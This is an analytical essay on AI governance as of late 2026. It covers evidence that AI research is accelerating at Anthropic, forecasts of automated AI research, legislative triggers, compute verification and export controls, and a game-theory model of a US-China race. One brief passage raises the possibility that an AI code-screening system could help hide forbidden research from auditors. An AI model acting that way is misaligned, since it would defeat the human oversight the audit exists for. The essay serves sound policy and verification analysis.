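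The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that the company's models climbed this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. METR's figure across developers is lower, at 1.4 times.

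Most of the METR team concluded from all the evidence they had seen that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Team members disagreed among themselves, and they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though it thinks other causes mattered a good deal in late 2025. Staff told METR that the gain comes mainly from people working with AI assistants, and that fully autonomous work may soon play a larger part. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats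 those answers as very weak evidence. The polls took little effort to answer, and even accurate answers would not mean the whole company was moving 12 times faster. If AI makes someone 12 times faster at half their work and no faster at the rest, they finish the whole job less than twice as fast.

There are reasonable grounds for giving AI less credit for the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which are a new kind of product, not an example of AI speeding up research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that greater spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also spend on staff and experiments. Anthropic was also partly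 catching up with its rivals, which would help explain why the figure across developers is lower.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. The redactions cover its analysis of several possible bottlenecks, including some of the most important material for predicting what comes next. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the assessment and isn't confident in its conclusion.

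### What forecasters made of it

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario of a fast takeoff, which many readers had thought wildly aggressive. The group focuses on the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that this would happen before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows the work. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

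| Method | When a company could do without human researchers |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's record of how much R&D it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

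The dates agree fairly well, but the methods rely on much of the same evidence, a good deal of it from one company over about a year, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The earliest date also moves back if the model has to match a slower acceleration in May as well. Before METR published, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. A result that surprising may be partly due to measurement error. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame their model, though they say they have not worked out what was wrong with it.

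Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people tend to merge. METR's findings are strong evidence that the automation of AI research will come sooner than he had thought. They are weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, which in the standard model is the question of whether a exceeds b. He follows the loop through its stages:

- More capable models supplied much more research labour than he had expected from a gain of that size.
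- Extra labour does seem to speed up research even when compute growth stays the same. This counts against the most extreme view of chip shortages, but not against a cap at several times today's pace.
- A given amount of research effort seems to have produced slightly more progress than he had thought.

Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to revise at least one of these upwards, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew much faster. If AI did not do much of the work, progress must have become easier to make, which is also a reason to expect an explosion. Even so, Davidson thinks it "could still go either way" and is less convinced than the AI Futures Project. He adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if that progress never accelerated on its own.

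### Evidence from real research tasks

The best case against these forecasts comes from records of what AI does at work. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares benchmark results with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their employees' use of agents. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. That length is about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for impossible requests and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

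Part of the gap arises because benchmark makers measure how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, whereas an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. The rest arises because real work is messy, while benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark automatically. Companies can train models on tasks of the same kind, so scores rise first where answers are easy to check.

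METR's newer tests support the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's chart of how long a task AI can complete, and added harder and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks test judgement, which a system would need to choose the direction of research as well as carry it out.

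Agents are improving at real tasks, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied a lot with the kind of work, and agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam's standard of 80% reliability hides much of this improvement. An agent that succeeds at half of its three-hour tasks can't replace a researcher, but it is very useful to one who can check the results.

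For this reason Naam's evidence weakens forecasts of full automation in 2027 more than it weakens METR's estimate of the present speed-up. It still weakens that estimate somewhat, since the AECI also consists of benchmarks and METR concedes that its focus on checkable tasks may exaggerate the acceleration. How long the gap would delay a takeoff depends on whether it stays the same size. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, and at METR's historical rate of one doubling every four months, AI would close it in 20 months. Naam replies that the real figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October. If that continues, governments have years to prepare. But four months is a short period, and his figures concern the start of a takeoff, so they give little indication of how long it would last.

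### Takeoff and government on one calendar

Suppose a takeoff follows the worked case and, after a year, an incident frightens people enough to act. By then software is 38 times better than at the start, and about 11 months remain. The table shows when various responses would take effect. The treaty delay is the time from the discovery of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol, the quickest treaty among the historical cases. The agency delay is roughly the time regulators took to shut reactors after Three Mile Island. The other delays are assumptions.

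| Response, starting in month 12 | Time needed | In force from | Software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | 2 weeks | Month 12½ | 48 times |
| Order from an agency with existing powers | 2 months | Month 14 | About 100 times |
| New statute at exceptional speed | 6 months | Month 18 | About 1,800 times |
| New statute at ordinary speed | At least 12 months | Month 24 or later | Beyond the end of the series |
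| Treaty | 43 months | Month 55 | Beyond the end of the series |

In the 16-month version of the model, only the two kinds of order would be in force before the end. In the 45-month version, an ordinary statute would have time to work, but a treaty begun in month 12 would still come too late. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project also tried a simple model of Davidson's, in which superintelligence arrives in around a year if better software alone can keep the feedback loop going. On that schedule, an alarm that took another year to develop would come too late to help.

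Emergency orders are the fastest option but the least legally secure. In April 1952 President Truman seized the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A president who ordered AI companies to stop training would face the same legal challenge. Biden's order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to report information, which is a much smaller step than making them stop work. An order that lasted eight weeks could still be valuable if Congress used the time to pass a law.

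Powers already in law are sturdier because a legislature has approved them, but few apply to AI beyond the European Commission's power to recall models.

Congress can legislate quickly in a crisis. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But lawmakers then mostly agreed about who the enemy was, and the president wanted the bill. An AI law would currently have neither advantage.

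Two leaders could announce parallel pauses much sooner than they could conclude a treaty, and negotiate the details afterwards. The nuclear powers did this with testing in 1958.

All these calculations count time from the beginning of a takeoff, but governments can also act before it begins. If the middle estimates in the AI Futures table are right, the Congress that meets in January 2027 will have roughly six to eleven months before a company no longer needs its researchers. That is enough time for an exceptional statute. A government could also slow the takeoff with an early and fairly crude measure, such as the waiting period that Amodei proposes, and use the months gained to write a better one.

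### Rules that take effect by themselves

A trigger is a measurement that a legislature links to a consequence in advance. For example, a law might require a company whose rate of progress reaches a certain level to stop using its newest models for research until a regulator has examined them. Legislators debate, draft and vote on the law before the takeoff, when a year's delay does little harm, so that during the takeoff somebody only has to take the measurement.

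In the worked case, a law triggered when progress reaches one and a half times its starting pace would take effect in the eighth month, when software is less than eight times better than at the start. The emergency order in the table comes nearly five months later because it had to wait for people to become frightened. A trigger also removes the need for a visible incident, and there might not be one during a takeoff.

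The difficulty is measuring the pace of progress. METR's staff had Anthropic's cooperation, unusually good access and 11 weeks, almost as long as the first doubling takes in the worked case. Their interval for the speedup still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If a law had set its threshold at a doubling of the pace, nobody could have said for certain whether Anthropic had crossed it. The law therefore has to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. It could apply the restriction unless the company shows that it is below the threshold.

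A safety threshold is a weak trigger for action when the company decides for itself whether it has crossed it and outsiders dispute that decision months later, as happened with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks from automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, whose METR colleagues did the work, goes further and thinks Anthropic has passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in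 its safety policy. Training dates given by the Indian Express show that Anthropic finished at least two more models between 15 July and the day METR published its doubts.

How long a trigger keeps working also depends on what it measures. METR warns that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, and a benchmark that every new model passes can no longer serve as a trigger. The share of a company's chips devoted to automated research should remain useful for longer. California wants companies to report this share every quarter. That would be often enough early in a takeoff, when S doubles about once between reports, but not between months 17 and 20 of the worked case, when S would double five times.

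A trigger can also stop a useful project by mistake, for example because a company has had a lucky year. That mistake is tolerable if it leads to a short pause and an inspection, but much harder to defend if it leads to an indefinite halt. Legislators might reasonably set a low threshold for a short pause and a high one for an indefinite halt.

### What secrecy does to the calendar

The public could not use the models that revealed the acceleration at Anthropic. The company finished training one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, and outsiders learned of them on 5 November. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once in the spring, when the Mythos model appeared, and that the underlying rate did not change. Anthropic's published risk report did not correct this impression. METR, which also saw the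 private version, said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Suppose the public always learns of AI progress four months late. In month 8 of the worked case, the company's real software is about three times better than the software the public knows about. In month 20 it is almost 60 times better, so people would be least well informed when they had the least time left to act.

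Anthropic's argument for secrecy has some merit. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish says that publishing exactly what is driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If rivals copied the methods, everyone would have less time. But this is a reason to keep the details from competitors, not from the government. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the full version. OpenAI thinks the law should require every leading developer to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement, and Naam, who doubts that a takeoff is near, also wants more disclosure.

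Confidential disclosure would help officials more than the public. A committee that read the unredacted report might learn of an acceleration months before voters did, but be unable to tell them why it was worried. Its members could act quickly only if the law already gave someone the power to act, because they would have no public alarm to help them pass a new law.

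## What enforcing a limit would take

Officials with the power to stop a company still need to know when to use it. They have to find out who owns the advanced chips, where those chips are and what they are computing. Monitoring is easier when AI development depends on large, expensive equipment than when it depends on files and ideas, which would matter more during a software intelligence explosion.

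### What officials could see

| What a state would control | What someone can observe | Who can observe it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Factory output and first sales | Chipmakers, export officials | Resales, and chips sold before tracking began |
| Large data centres | Cooling equipment, power use, permits | Anyone with satellite images, power companies | Small sites, and the purpose of large ones |
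| Training runs | Logs, power draw, traffic between chips | The company and any inspectors it admits | Runs on undeclared chips |
| Unreleased models at work inside companies | Computing records, staff accounts | The company and resident auditors | Almost everything, from outside |
| Research | Papers, hiring, code | Anyone for papers, auditors for code | Unpublished ideas and small experiments |
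| Released or stolen weights | Public downloads, some thefts | Hosting sites, security staff | Every later copy |

Chips are the best starting point because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all of the chips, and three firms supply the fast memory they need. With those companies' help, governments could track every new chip from the factory onwards. Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder but would still be unable to account for about a million chips.

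Satellites can find a large data centre without anyone's permission, mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 chips the equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. One image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed every smaller one. Small sites are also hard to pick out from electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-chip site. If the owner is trying to hide it, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

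Regulators can find a data centre without learning what it is used for, and the use of unreleased models is even harder to see from outside. A chip running an automated researcher looks much like one answering customers' questions, although the company's own records would show the difference.

Somebody therefore has to be inside the company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests full-time auditors and cites the precedent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The paper also suggests having AI systems screen companies' code for forbidden research and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. But then somebody has to check that the screening system is competent and isn't helping to hide the research.

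Research leaves few physical traces. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and he knows of no method that could find every cluster that small. Human researchers at least publish papers, keep notes and have colleagues who know what they are working on, but an automated researcher may have no colleagues for an inspector to interview, and its owner can copy it in minutes.

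Once a model's weights are public or stolen, a state can do little to control their use. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, acknowledges that people can copy weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to some frontier models than the US government has. A limit on new models therefore needs security rules that protect existing models' weights before they leak.

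### From a registry to checks inside the chip

Verification would begin with a registry of each chip's serial number, owner and location. Owners could lie, so officials would need ways to check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several that a government could have working in about a year.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its own secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 400 kilometres away. Nvidia is developing a version of this. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The method works only while a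 chip is switched on and connected, and a capable adversary might fool it. Officials could also pick serial numbers at random and give owners a day or two to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy. This would inconvenience owners, but data centres already replace chips that fail.

A registry covers only declared chips. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors faced the same problem in Iraq in the late 1980s, when they concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. Officials would need satellites, power and sales records, and informants to look for undeclared chips.

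The next step is to check what the declared chips have been used for, and Shavit has the most complete design for this. At random moments, a chip's built-in software records a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The company separately keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector later picks chips at random, reads their fingerprints and asks for the matching records. Tests that include repeating parts of the training should show whether the recorded run could have produced those fingerprints. A company that refuses to cooperate looks guilty, as it would in a financial audit.

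Inspectors need to check only a sample of chips, because a large run uses many chips and one incriminating chip is enough to expose it. If a forbidden run used a share q of all chips, the chance that n random inspections miss all of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. If the run used one chip in a thousand, 2,300 inspections give a 90% chance of catching it. Shavit's formula also allows for chips that happened to record nothing useful. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere among ten million fast chips, within a month of its end, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

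A lower limit takes more inspections to enforce, because a smaller run uses fewer chips. Scher and colleagues set their limit at 10²⁴ operations. By Shavit's formula, enforcing it across 20 million H100s would take about 1.5 million inspections a year and some 1,500 inspectors, which is still a small agency. The bigger problem is that many existing chips lack the security features his design requires. Others do unrelated work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish this from training, so he would have to exempt some chips.

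Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, try to avoid depending on any single method. They describe six, each of which might eventually be enough by itself:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
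- ordinary intelligence work.

The sensors would let inspectors compare a data centre's power use with its declared jobs, and ask about the difference if the power use implies far more computation than those jobs account for. Unlike security features inside the chip, these external devices could work with existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a way to monitor network traffic that could be useful to two governments that distrust each other's hardware. But it doesn't cover undeclared chips, and neither does most of the technical work.

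| Tool | When it could be ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Now | Slow, and not continuous |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Now | Nobody knows how much they would miss |
| Satellite searches | Now, above about 10 megawatts | Small or hidden sites |
| Registry, delay checks, random returns | About a year | Undeclared chips |
| Traffic interception and power sensors | Probably years | Unsolved technical problems |
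| Tamper-resistant checks inside chips | Probably years | Older chips may need replacing |

Existing tools mostly rely on people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as deployable today, but cites experts who think the most demanding audits, designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible. A government facing a takeoff in 2027 would have to depend mainly on inspectors, company records and frightened employees.

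### How long a compute ceiling lasts

Better algorithms steadily weaken a fixed ceiling on training compute. Suppose the largest training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations and a new law sets the ceiling at 10²⁵, which is 50 times lower. If algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, a run at the ceiling will match the old frontier after t years, where

gᵗ = 50, so t = ln 50 ÷ ln g

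| Yearly gain from algorithms (g) | Years until a run at the ceiling matches the old frontier | Ceiling needed after two years to allow no more capability than at first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.6 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 2.2 | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 10 times | 1.7 | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 60 times | About 1 | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

Nobody knows the right value of g. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds values from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, though it describes this method as quite unreliable. Because gains compound, g could reach about 60 if AI made algorithmic research 3.7 times as fast, since a yearly gain of 3 would become 3 to the power of 3.7. That acceleration is fairly modest by the standards of a software intelligence explosion, and it would use up a 50-fold margin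 in a year.

Even so, the ceiling would hold back the frontier. The compute used for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, and better algorithms make that compute three times as effective each year. Together, these gains increase effective compute about 15-fold a year. After 3.6 years without a ceiling, the frontier would have about 15,000 times today's effective compute. With the ceiling, it would be back at today's level.

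To hold capability down for longer, a regulator has to keep lowering the compute ceiling, and every reduction makes violations easier to hide. At 40% of full speed, about 800 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in a year, far fewer than the 10,000 that satellites can reliably find. After two years of threefold annual efficiency gains, a violator would need only about 90 chips to reach the new ceiling. So even at the start, a government could not count on finding secret sites by satellite and would have to know where the chips had gone.

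A ban that also covered experiments would make the ceiling last longer. Many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so researchers need a lot of computing power to find out which ones work at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains also depend on scale. Earlier research had put ten years of algorithmic progress at a factor of 22,000, but the factor may have been only about 20 for very small models. If limits on experiments halved the pace of progress, a threefold yearly gain would fall to about 1.7-fold, and the ceiling would last just over seven years instead of 3.6. With a 60-fold yearly gain, it would last almost two years instead of one.

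Scher guesses that criminal penalties could cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate mainly reflects how people and investors would respond to the law. A state running a secret project could ignore the penalties, and automated researchers could replace some of the people who left.

Progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the improvement it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer. After another jump like that, a yearly review might come too late, so the regulator would need the power to lower the ceiling at short notice. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only four specify a ceiling, and those ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the gap between the lowest and highest ceilings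 equals about six years of algorithmic progress.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes capping both the training and the operation of AI systems. It would limit operating speed to 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do. If this cap applied to all copies of a model combined, it would limit how many automated researchers a company could run, regardless of the cost of training.

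### What export controls have shown

The United States has been trying to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China since October 2022. This is the closest thing to a real test of compute controls, and many of the chips have still reached China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power for AI. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI added up publicly alleged cases, which come to almost 300,000, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also made a separate estimate from the number of sellers in China and the amounts they sold. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement gives the estimate some support, but both depend on guesses about unobserved smuggling, and the assumed detection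 rate ranges from 10% to 80%.

Other evidence suggests that the problem is large. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. The data were patchy and the sellers may have exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found in September that restricted chips were still reaching China.

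In the largest prosecution so far, the US government has accused three men affiliated with the server maker Supermicro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors say servers worth $2.5 billion went to a company that was passing them on. According to the indictment, inspectors saw non-working replicas, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. No court has tested these claims yet. If they are true, a visit by inspectors, the best-established method of verification, failed because nobody checked that the machines worked.

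The agency in charge, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little. The alleged Supermicro scheme alone involved more than five times that amount. In March 2026, a House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

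With so few officials, the government depends on sellers to check their own customers. In the first week of December 2026, Congress examined how well that had worked by questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, first in private with House committee leaders and then in public before the Senate Banking Committee. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could count only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Lawmakers also asked about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and he denied giving her confidential information.

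Huang told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Nvidia had found no diversion of its chips to China. But Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list that June, and that Huang said he could not recall when he had learned of it. He maintained that his statements were truthful. After the general counsel testified, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia had probably had the controls of a video game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reports that Huang told the senators Nvidia had since appointed a chief compliance officer and deployed a tool to detect smuggling.

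Whatever Huang knew, a company that profits from each sale has a weak incentive to investigate its buyers. An AI developer that had to report its own violations would have a similarly weak incentive to look for them.

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without smuggling them, because they can generally rent them in other countries without breaking American rules. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, mostly from domestic companies and remote access. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, called this remote access unacceptable at a hearing reproduced in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Enforcing a limit on training would require tracking who uses a chip as well as where it is.

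The rules have also changed, so some of what looks like failed enforcement is a change in policy. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped Biden-era limits on exports to many countries, then agreed to let Nvidia and a competitor sell some chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) describes how Huang pressed for looser rules while many in Congress wanted tighter ones.

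Still, the controls have had some effect. The smuggled chips amount to about 3% of the world's stock. Epoch AI expects Huawei, a leading Chinese chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory seem to hold much better than restrictions on finished chips, probably because a lithography machine is far larger, rarer and harder to resell than a server.

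How much the leak matters depends on the purpose of the control. If the United States wants to stay ahead of China, it can tolerate losing 3% of the world's chips. If it wants to enforce a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations per training run, it can't, because 660,000 H100s could complete more than 800 runs of that size every year. This comparison somewhat understates how well a treaty could work, because the Chinese government would have promised to help find the chips, whereas under export controls it is legal to sell them inside China.

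### The price of enforcement

The direct costs look modest. Employing 1,500 inspectors would cost $450 million a year even at $300,000 each, the same as the export agency's requested budget. Hardware could cost much more. Replacing a million insecure chips would cost about $31 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. The largest cost would probably be the products and profits that companies gave up. That is hard to estimate because it depends on how valuable the forbidden models would have been.

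Limits on research would intrude most on privacy. The 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, search warrants, sting operations and lie detectors, whose reliability is unproven. He warns that some of the mechanisms may prove undesirable on closer inspection. He also observes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than closely monitoring people. If machines come to do most of the research, enforcement could become less intrusive for humans, provided inspectors can find the machines.

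Baker and colleagues worry that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. A device that can report what a chip is doing might also be able to switch it off, and whoever controlled enough of these devices could shut down a rival's economy or a domestic critic's business. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action and limiting oversight to operations that use thousands of chips for months.

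A falling compute ceiling makes that second safeguard hard to keep. At first the rules affect a few giant companies, then universities and small firms, and eventually anyone with a rack of good chips. Shavit considers surveillance of people's personal computers highly unacceptable on ethical grounds, and most voters would surely agree. This is a strong reason to treat a compute ceiling as a way to gain a few years, after which a government would have to choose between intrusive enforcement and a limit that has little effect.

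### The least demanding regime that could bind

A much lighter regime might work for a short time, because a takeoff in the next year or two would most likely begin inside one of a handful of companies whose main data centres are already known. The government could regulate only these companies. They would register their large clusters, keep records of every major computing job, and secure their model weights before training a stronger model. Auditors appointed and paid by the state would work on site, with access to the records and the staff.

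The limit would apply to the feedback loop, through something like California's proposed cap on automated AI research or Amodei's waiting period. A ceiling on training compute, which the regulator could lower at short notice, would serve as a backstop. A company that could not show it was complying would have to stop the relevant work until it could. Auditors could start with logs, interviews and spot checks, none of which requires new hardware.

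A limit enforced by audits would constrain developers only if the auditors had enough technical skill to recognise restricted research that had been relabelled, and if an order to stop took effect within days. Audits would probably miss a secret project, and the limit would weaken as capable models became cheap enough for smaller organisations to build. Developers in other countries would also remain free to continue.

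## Whether rival states would keep to a limit

American auditors have no authority to inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou. The Chinese government would have to inspect it or let someone else in, and would probably do so only if it expected China to be better off under a limit than in a race. The American government faces the same choice about its own companies. Fear of AI can change whether each government prefers a limit or a race.

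### How fear changes the incentives

Suppose each government assigns a score to each possible outcome. If both countries keep to a limit, each gets 0. If one wins the race safely, it gets 20 and the loser gets −20. If there is a catastrophe, both get −100, whoever built the AI. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

Now suppose both governments think the risk of catastrophe is small. They put it at 5% if one country races alone and at 10% if both race, because competition makes them hurry. The table gives the average score for the United States, then for China.

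| Small risk | China keeps to the limit | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps to the limit** | 0, 0 | −24, 14 |
| **US races** | 14, −24 | −10, −10 |

Whatever China does, the United States does better by racing, and the same is true for China. So both race and score −10, although both would have scored 0 if neither had raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and signing a treaty does not solve it, because each side would still gain by cheating.

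If both governments instead think that winning would probably be fatal too, the scores change. In this case, the risk is 50% if one country races and 55% if both do.

| Large risk | China keeps to the limit | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps to the limit** | 0, 0 | −60, −40 |
| **US races** | −40, −60 | −55, −55 |

A government whose rival complies now loses 40 points by cheating, instead of gaining 14. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side wants to comply as long as it is assured that the other will. A government that expects its rival to race still does slightly better by racing too (−55 against −60). Mistrust could therefore break the agreement, though the two sides need less trust the more dangerous they both think the race is.

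| Risk if one country races alone | How confident each side must be that the other will comply |
|---|---|
| 5% | No amount of confidence is enough |
| 20% | 73% |
| 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 11% |

(The risk when both race is always five points higher.) Inspections make each side more confident, and alarm lowers the confidence it needs, so more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other.

With these scores, racing against a compliant rival stops being worthwhile when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 20 ÷ (20 + 100), or about 17%. A leader who accepts the common expert estimate of 10% would still race. If that leader scored a catastrophe at −1,000, the threshold would fall to about 2%. I made up these scores. Real governments are also divided and can change course when they see a rival cheating. The prospect of such a response makes cheating less attractive in a slow contest, but in a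 rapid takeoff the cheat might win before anyone could respond.

Alarm on one side isn't enough to make both states keep to a limit. If American leaders put the risk at 50% and Chinese leaders put it at 5%, China races whatever the United States does. If the Americans know this, they have to choose between a payoff of −60 for holding back and −55 for racing, so they race too, despite their fear. Each leadership also has to know that the other is afraid, which is difficult if both are trying to sound confident.

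### What the two leaders say

President Trump expressed both attitudes at a single press conference on 20 November. He said "Whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026), using his administration's name for AI, which is short for super intelligence. He also said the problem with the technology is that "it may be too super" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). His usual view is closer to the first remark. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, he had called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements to watch (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

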